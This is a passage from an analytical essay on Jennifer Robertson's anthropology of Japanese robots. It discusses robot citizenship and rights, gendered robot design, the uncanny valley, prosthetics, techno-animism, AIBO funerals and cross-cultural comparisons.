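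Saudi Arabia's case resembles the Japanese one Robertson describes, because the state rarely naturalises the foreigners who clean its homes but gave symbolic citizenship to a robot. But Saudi Arabia has neither the *ie* nor an Astro Boy tradition, which suggests that the appeal of publicity may explain such gestures better than Japanese ideas of kinship do.

Shortly afterwards, Tokyo's Shibuya Ward gave a special residency card to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy, whose face combines photographs of local residents. The ward wanted to make it easier for people to talk to their local government, according to BioEdge's *Japanese grant residency to AI chatbot*. The World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017) treats the card as part of a trend towards recognising artificial citizens and residents, and as a reason to settle the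 legal and ethical framework before machines reach human-level consciousness. A publicity card doesn't support that conclusion. Robertson instead uses such cases to ask about the people whom citizenship leaves out.

Later writers have used this material in different ways. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, cites reports on both Sophia and Shibuya Mirai. Schroeder's *Robots and Rights* has a section on Jones's proposed register, alongside sections on the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Gray cites Robertson on a cultural point, her challenge to the belief that the Japanese are natural robot lovers. Robertson contributes a case that others can use in the debate on rights, but she offers no theory of what would entitle a robot to rights.

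### The philosophers' positions

Robots could have some rights without having all the rights humans have. Gunkel (2020), in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, starts from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. A robot could have one of these without the rest. For instance, two French lawyers have proposed a right to privacy for domestic social robots, to protect the data of the families they live with. Granting that right would not require giving the robots a right to vote. In Hohfeld's terms, Paro's register gave the robot no claim against anyone, no power to change a legal relationship, no freedom it had lacked and no protection from being switched off or sold.

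One case for robot rights rests on what a robot can do or feel. If a machine could suffer or had interests, ignoring them because it is made of silicon would be arbitrary. Hilary Putnam, whom Robertson cites, argued in 1964 that discriminating against a synthetic being for its hard body parts would be as silly as discriminating by skin colour. This is a strong argument about a possible machine, and it explains why a judgment about today's robots can't settle the question for later ones. Robertson's evidence has little bearing on it, because nobody examined Paro's inner life before listing a father for it on a family register, and she denies that any robot in service is truly autonomous. Someone who holds this view should regard the register as irrelevant, and might even object that it rewards a cute appearance.

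Coeckelbergh and Gunkel start from relationships, arguing that in practice people give others moral standing through the way they meet and live with them. Nobody can look directly into another being's mind, so if rights require proof of consciousness, they may never be granted. Gunkel adds that the division of the world into persons and property is arguably arbitrary and specific to certain cultures. He says he can't answer the question of whether any robot should have rights.

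The relational approach of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel describes Robertson's account of Paro well, because people give the machine a place in a family without asking about its mind. The approach fits badly with her contrast between Japanese and Western ethics, however, since Coeckelbergh is Belgian and Gunkel American. The family register also raises a problem for using relationships to justify rights. A foreign husband has a closer relationship with his wife than any inventor has with a robot seal, yet he appears only as a note in the margin of her register. A theory that bases rights on relationships needs criteria for which ones count and who decides, or it may endorse the exclusions that a society already practises. Gunkel could reply that he aims to question the categories behind such exclusions, but that reply needs some standard beyond existing relationships.

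Relationships with robots can also gain recognition without the robots gaining rights. *Asimov's Laws Have Been Rewritten in Japan (again)* describes a grassroots campaign called Robot Friendly, which supplies shops with a sticker giving customers permission to bring in their robot.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2021) take the opposing view in *Debunking Robot Rights*, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They argue that a seemingly autonomous robot is always a system of machines and people that runs on human labour and natural resources. They compare robot rights to corporate rights, which in their view have damaged American elections and weakened workers and consumers. Giving a robot rights could likewise help its maker escape responsibility. They would rather discuss the duties of the companies that profit from robots and the harm to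 people with the least power.

Robertson's work supports much of this. The hidden operators and heavily edited films she describes show the human labour behind seemingly independent machines, and her comparison with Korean residents gives priority to excluded people. But the Japanese documents do not show that recognising robots harms anyone. Foreign residents joined the resident register nine years after Astro Boy got his certificate, and no one lost a benefit because Paro was registered as having a father. Her case also cannot establish that machines could never hold rights, because that is a claim about what machines are. Her 2014 article leaves that question open.

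### The law on AI personhood

Gunkel writes that a European resolution on civil law rules for robotics proposed extending some aspects of legal personality to robots, and that more than 250 scientists, engineers and other specialists signed an open letter against it. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* notes that supporters of electronic personhood argue that some legal rights don't depend on being human, conscious or sentient. For example, a robot that could own assets might compensate the people it injures.

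The law in 2025 and 2026 has mostly favored opponents of robot rights. In January 2025, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under Japanese patent law, and in March a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author. Utah passed a law in 2024 barring legal personhood for AI. The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the companies and people who supply and use AI systems, and the EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product for which a manufacturer can be liable.

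Jones's robot register would suit this approach. It would give each robot an identity number and name its maker, programmer, owner and user, so that an injured person could find out who was responsible. He would treat robots as "perpetual children" in law, with humans answering for what they do. He stresses that he isn't defending the *koseki* as a way to govern people, and that its discrimination is useful only when it sorts machines. He adds that a self-aware robot might one day move to a higher register or leave the system altogether, but he considers that science fiction. Such a register would list Shibata as Paro's maker, with liability for harm, rather than as its father.

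## What explains how robots look and how people respond to them

Robertson attributes the look of Japanese robots to the social conventions their designers grew up with. In *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot*, Kovacic describes a two-way influence in Robertson's book, in which a neo-traditionalist society shapes robots and robot policy shapes society. Other writers cite Japanese religion, in which things have spirit, or a psychology that all humans share. These explanations can be combined, but they predict different things. If convention matters most, robots should change when designers or their customers do. If psychology matters most, people everywhere should recoil from the same faces. If religion does, acceptance of robots should depend on belief.

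### Robo-sexism

Robertson separates sex, which concerns bodies, from gender, which consists of learned conventions of dress, posture, gesture and speech. In daily life, people judge one another's sex by clothes and voices rather than anatomy. She borrows the term "cultural genitals" for these signs. A humanoid robot has only the signs its makers give it, and in what Robertson calls "robo-sexism", they choose conventional ones.

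Alsok's security robot, Guard Robot D1, is bulky, and its dark blue colouring resembles a police uniform. Flower Robotics' Posy is a slender white robot in a gossamer dress. The company modelled it on a flower girl at a church wedding and intended it to work as a receptionist.

HRP-4C, a gynoid from the research institute AIST, debuted at a Tokyo fashion show in March 2009. Its engineers took its dimensions from a database of Japanese bodies and its face from a composite photograph of five female employees. At 158 centimetres it is as tall as the average young Japanese woman, but it weighs only 43 kilograms with its battery, about ten kilograms less than average. Robertson also pointed out in The American Interest that its plastic costume accentuates the bosom and buttocks. The low weight could have an engineering reason, since a light machine is easier to move and does less damage if it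 falls, but the costume's shape has no such reason.

People can read the same signs of gender differently. Mitsubishi named its robot Wakamaru after a twelfth-century samurai, and the robot's conical body combines samurai armour with the *hakama*, a pleated skirt worn over a man's kimono. When Robertson shows her Michigan students a picture, almost all of them see a petticoat and take the robot for female. Mitsubishi originally called it "he" in English and added the masculine suffix *-kun* to its name in Japanese, but since 2010 the company's website has described it as neither male nor female. On one English page, Robertson noticed that "Wakamaru" appeared in a different typeface wherever "he" or "his" would once have been, and she wondered whether her own lectures had made roboticists defensive. The change of wording shows that a company can drop a robot's gender without rebuilding the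 robot.

Robertson compares robots with the single-sex casts of Kabuki and Takarazuka to explain how signs of gender work. Takarazuka's best-known show, *The Rose of Versailles*, is about Oscar, a girl whose father raises her as a boy to continue a family of generals. Women who play such roles show that a woman can excel at masculinity, but they do it by keeping to a strict division between masculine and feminine behaviour. The two Wakamaru robots in Hirata's 2008 play kept to the same division. One wore a bow tie and let its arms hang at its sides. The other wore an apron, spoke more slowly in a higher voice, and kept its arms close to its body. Since they were the same model, the contrast between "male" and "female" came entirely from costume, voice and direction.

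Ishiguro argues that people will communicate best with a robot that looks and behaves like a person, and that researchers need such robots to study how people interact with each other. This may explain why an android has a gender at all, but not why the guard is male and the receptionist female. Consumers also have some influence. In 2011, when Ishiguro's laboratory was training Geminoid-F, a gynoid, as a hospital intake nurse, consumers asked why only female robots were learning the job. The laboratory changed the robot's hair and clothes, lowered its voice and introduced it as a man, Kurokawa-kun. Robertson is right that the stereotype was a convention, and in this case the laboratory dropped it after only a few questions.

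*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) reviews 35 papers on gendered robots, selected from 553 search results and published between 2005 and 2021, with 3,902 participants. The review included only experiments in which researchers had given the same humanoid at least two genders, so that differences between robot bodies could not explain the results. A robot's gender did not affect how much people liked or accepted it. Gender had its strongest effect on stereotyping. Makers therefore have little evidence that a feminine receptionist robot will be more welcome, and they risk reinforcing a stereotype by building one.

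In 60% of these papers the participants were young adults, presumably students, so the result may not hold for the old people care robots are meant for. Designers cannot avoid the problem just by leaving out signs of gender, because people attribute gender even to the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Some of the experiments predate Robertson's 2010 article on robo-sexism, so she did not introduce the subject to researchers in human-robot interaction. Her distinctive contribution was to trace the stereotypes to theatre, funding and the upbringing of engineers, which experiments comparing two versions of one robot cannot do.

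### The uncanny valley

The engineer Masahiro Mori published his essay on the uncanny valley in 1970, in a journal of the oil company Esso's Japanese branch. One of his examples was a robot at that year's world fair in Osaka, which had 29 artificial muscles in its face for smiling. Its inventor had explained that the smile had to form quickly, because one that forms too slowly becomes a creepy grin.

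In *No Place for Robots*, Robertson examines two graphs that Mori drew. The horizontal axis on both shows likeness to a human, from 0 to 100%. The vertical axis shows *shinwakan*, a feeling of familiarity or affinity, which can be negative. On the simpler graph, the line rises past a toy robot, drops sharply below zero, and climbs again to a puppet from *bunraku*, Japanese puppet theatre.

The other graph has separate lines for still things and moving things. On the line for still things, stuffed animals are at the first peak and a corpse is at the bottom of the valley, with a realistic artificial hand nearby. The line for moving things rises and falls more steeply. It climbs from industrial robots to humanoids, then drops to a zombie. As it rises again, it passes a motorised artificial hand and a physically disabled person, both below zero, before it reaches the puppet, an ill person and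 a healthy person.

The axes of the uncanny valley graph have no fixed intervals, and Mori based the curves on his own impressions. He said in 2012 that he had meant the valley as advice to designers rather than as a scientific statement. He had read that brain measurements confirmed it, but said they did not explain why people had the eerie feeling.

One of Robertson's objections is to translating *bukimi*, which means eerie or ominous, as "uncanny". The critic Jasia Reichardt used that word in 1978, and the roboticist Karl MacDorman kept it in his 2012 translation because it was already in wide use. Many scholars have since linked Mori to Freud's essay on the uncanny, though Mori mentions neither Freud nor psychology. Robertson is right about this, but the mistake matters more in literary criticism than in experiments, because an experimenter who asks people how eerie a face looks is asking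 about *bukimi* regardless of the translation.

The label "disabled person" on Mori's graph is a more serious problem. MacDorman left it out of his version, perhaps out of respect, so English readers couldn't see what Mori had assumed. Mori took the "average, healthy person" as his standard observer and imagined a woman shrieking when she shook an artificial hand in dim light. Robertson replies that age, education, religion, culture and physical ability probably affect what people find disturbing. Discomfort around disabled people surely depends in part on upbringing and on knowing disabled people. If it belongs on the same curve as discomfort around robots, the curve may partly reflect the prejudices of its time rather than a fixed human response.

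She also argues that Mori left out time. Ishiguro and his colleagues found that observers took two seconds to realise that a figure making slight movements was an android, and concluded that very brief encounters would avoid the valley. Robertson uses the same finding to argue that the eerie feeling lasts only a second or two. This doesn't follow, because the experiment measured how long people took to notice the android, not how they felt afterwards. She makes a more promising argument in a footnote, citing the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch's suggestion that repeated encounters greatly weaken uncanny feelings. Researchers could test that by asking the same people about the same android over several weeks.

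Some people get used to androids quickly. In 2006 Ishiguro's laboratory built Geminoid HI-1, a remote-controlled double of him. The anthropologist Fabio Gygi writes in *Robot Companions* that operators usually began to identify with the android after about five minutes. When someone poked its cheek, they reacted as if their own had been touched, although the machine sent them no sensation. But the operators were controlling the android, and a patient who meets one across a desk may feel differently.

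Robertson also doubts that the uncanny valley matters much to the Japanese. She found about 10,000 English-language publications on it from the previous decade but only 246 in Japanese, 78 of them about Ishiguro's androids, and concluded that it is largely a preoccupation of English-speaking scholars. The count is a rough guide, since Japanese engineers also publish in English.

MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, gives a better reason to question her conclusion. He finds the same warning in the playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724), who thought that surface realism alone lacked soul. Mori believed that humanoids could win people's affection without the risk of eeriness that androids carry. The parallel shows that unease about artificial humans has a long history in Japan. It is weaker evidence that the unease is universal, because Chikamatsu wrote for the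 puppet theatre and Mori put one of its puppets on his graph, so both may owe their taste to the same tradition.

Even if the uncanny valley is real, it explains only part of how robots look. It gives designers a reason to avoid nearly human faces, but Ishiguro still builds robots with them.

### Prosthetics, robot suits and eugenics

Mori called the realistic artificial hand pathetic and recommended a cool, hip one instead. Robertson objects that he put the observer's comfort before the wearer's needs and made disabled people responsible for other people's unease. This objection is one source of her criticism of cyborg-ableism and its single standard of the normal body.

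The idea is harder to apply to actual prosthetic limbs. In her book, Robertson presents the designers Sophie de Oliveira Barata and Shunji Yamanaka, whose imaginative prosthetics are not meant to look like flesh. They look similar to what Mori recommended, though wearers choose them for a different reason. Most Japanese makers produce lifelike limbs that let people go about their lives almost as if they had no disability. These limbs may reinforce the standard Robertson criticises, but someone tired of being stared at has a good reason to want one.

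Robot suits are motorised frames that support or strengthen the wearer's body. Robertson told Huang that technology from Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO had been used in an exoskeleton and a lower-back support for nurses. In 2010 she called the use of robotics to enhance people's physical and cognitive abilities "eugenic cybernetics". When Tamari asked how this related to her earlier research on eugenics in interwar Japan, Robertson defined the term and gave robot suits for ageing and disabled people as an example.

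The link between a back support and eugenics is weak. Robertson describes the eugenics programmes of the twentieth century as practising selective reproduction and elimination, whereas a back support does not affect who has children or who lives. The two may share a national ideal of the fit body, and HRP-4C, with its average height and unusually low weight, is a good example of that ideal. "Cyborg-ableism", the term in the 2018 book, is more accurate because it describes a criticism of the ideal without suggesting selective breeding.

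### Shinto and techno-animism

In her 2010 essay, Robertson put Shinto "foremost" among the cultural reasons Japanese people see robots as benign. In Shinto, she wrote, vital forces called *kami* are present in trees, rocks, insects and people, and also in dolls, cars and robots. She added that *inochi*, the Japanese word for life, can mean the essential quality of a manufactured thing such as a puppet. On this account, robots are living things and part of the natural world.

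The anthropologist Anne Allison had already used the term "techno-animism" in 2006 for the way Japanese consumer culture treats toys and gadgets as alive. Kitano's *Animism, Rinri, Modernization*, which Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2022) summarise in a report on AI ethics, describes animism, *rinri* (ethics) and modernisation as the basis of Japanese robotics. The idea is also popular outside universities. Green Shinto's *Robot animism* (2019), a blog post about an article by Joi Ito, repeats Tezuka's remark that Japanese people accept robots easily.

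Gygi, who finds Robertson's work otherwise excellent, objects that her articles of 2007, 2010 and 2014 repeat the passage on Shinto almost word for word. Historians know very little about early Shinto. He traces the picture of it as a peaceful nature religion to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, who wanted to connect national identity with an original faith. He also points out that factories widely held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s but dropped them as robots became common. Novelty explains this change better than religious belief does, because workers who believed that every robot housed a sacred being would have had as much reason to hold a ceremony for the hundredth robot as for the first.

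An old temple story supports Gygi's view. In the story, which is set in 1082, a statue of the Buddha Amida steps down from its altar, joins a priest who is walking around it and tells him that he is slow. The priest stops in astonishment. Gygi argues that people remember such stories because they don't expect statues to move.

Gray notes that by 2018 Robertson had become more cautious and was challenging the image of a "robot-loving" Japan. White and Katsuno, in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), cite Robertson for the observation that roboticists invoke animist beliefs to explain why Japanese people like robots. An anthropologist can then treat animism as a claim engineers make about their work and ask what they gain by making it.

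But she did not give up the older explanation entirely. In a review for the University of Tokyo (2020), Borthwick criticises the last chapter for basing its account of religion on generalisations about Buddhism and Shinto. The University of California Press summary still describes Japan as arguably the first post-industrial society to embrace the prospect of living with robots. In 2020, Robertson told Huang that people in Japan hold funerals for calligraphy brushes and dolls because of a belief that everything has *kami*.

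### Robot funerals

The best-known robot funerals are for AIBO, the robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. Sony ended the line in 2006 and stopped servicing the older models. A former employee then set up a repair company, A-FUN. The company needed parts from broken dogs, but some owners found it hard to give theirs up. Kōfukuji, a Buddhist temple in Chiba Prefecture, agreed to hold memorial services.

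White and Katsuno describe a service for 109 robots held there in spring 2018, with about fifty people present. The priest, Bungen Ōi, chanted from the Lotus Sutra and released the robots' spirits from their bodies, and a small humanoid recited the closing sutra. A-FUN's staff, who outnumbered the owners, then packed the dogs into boxes and sent them off to be used for parts.

Robertson discusses temple services for robots in her book, and she told Huang that they tended to be one-off events because they were expensive and hard to organise. Kōfukuji is an exception, since it held two services in 2015 and was still holding them three years later. But she is right that such services are not a general custom. Ōi said that no other priest would perform a ceremony like his, and his depended on a company that needed spare parts.

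The service does draw on religion. Japanese people have held rites for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, and Ōi's prayer denied any difference between animate and inanimate things. Yet Ōi said he had not understood the Buddhist teaching that mountains and grasses have Buddha-nature until he felt it through AIBO. His affection for a robot helped him understand the doctrine, which reverses the cause and effect that techno-animists usually suppose.

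Sony's engineers had worked to create that affection. They aimed for *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", and made AIBO develop through four stages from infancy to adulthood. They also rewrote two of Asimov's laws, so that the robot should love its owners but sometimes say nasty things to them. They based its emotions on Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere recognise some facial expressions, so the supposedly Japanese attachment to AIBO drew on a theory of universal psychology.

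Disobedience seems to have helped owners grow attached to their robots. Gygi retells a case in which an AIBO pushed its head through a paper screen at an owners' meeting. Its owner put this down to the dog's reckless personality, though an engineer would have called it a sensor fault. Gygi compares this with drivers anywhere who suspect malice when their car breaks down. Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, likewise sees both a universal tendency and a Japanese one in the ceremonies. Most likely, design and ordinary human psychology create the attachment, and Buddhism gives some owners a familiar way to end it.

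### Astro Boy and comparisons between countries

Popular culture is a simpler explanation than religion for the friendly image of Japanese robots. Robertson saw posters or figures of Astro Boy in every robot laboratory she visited. She contrasts him with the killer machines of the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films. The elderly LOVOT owner whom Gray interviewed also mentioned characters like Doraemon as a reason Japanese people accept robots at home.

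This is good evidence of what inspired engineers, but they are not typical of the public. Robertson's own history of robots also shows that a story does not determine how its audience feels. *R.U.R.* started the Japanese craze for robots, even though it ends with the robots killing all but one human being.

Comparative research can test whether Japanese people respond to robots differently from others. For *From "Made In" to Mukokuseki*, Seaborn, Kotani and Pennefather (2024) showed photographs of nine robots to 202 people in the United States and Japan to find out whether robots look as if they come from anywhere. *Mukokuseki* means "without nationality". Only some of the robots did, and the answers varied between countries and individuals. How human a robot seemed and how similar to themselves people found it appeared to matter most.

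Robertson had told Tamari that roboticists reproduce a conventional national identity by giving their machines generic "Japanese" faces. The experiment makes this plausible for very humanlike robots, but suggests that people may not be able to tell a designer's nationality from the look of other robots. The experiment tested how people classified robots, not whether they liked them.

High approval of robot care in Japanese surveys is evidence for a cultural explanation only if people elsewhere answer the same questions and approve less. Robertson wrote in 2020 that people in many cultures had become much more comfortable with devices such as Alexa, Siri and the Roomba. None of these has a human body, and Shinto and Astro Boy are unlikely to explain their popularity.
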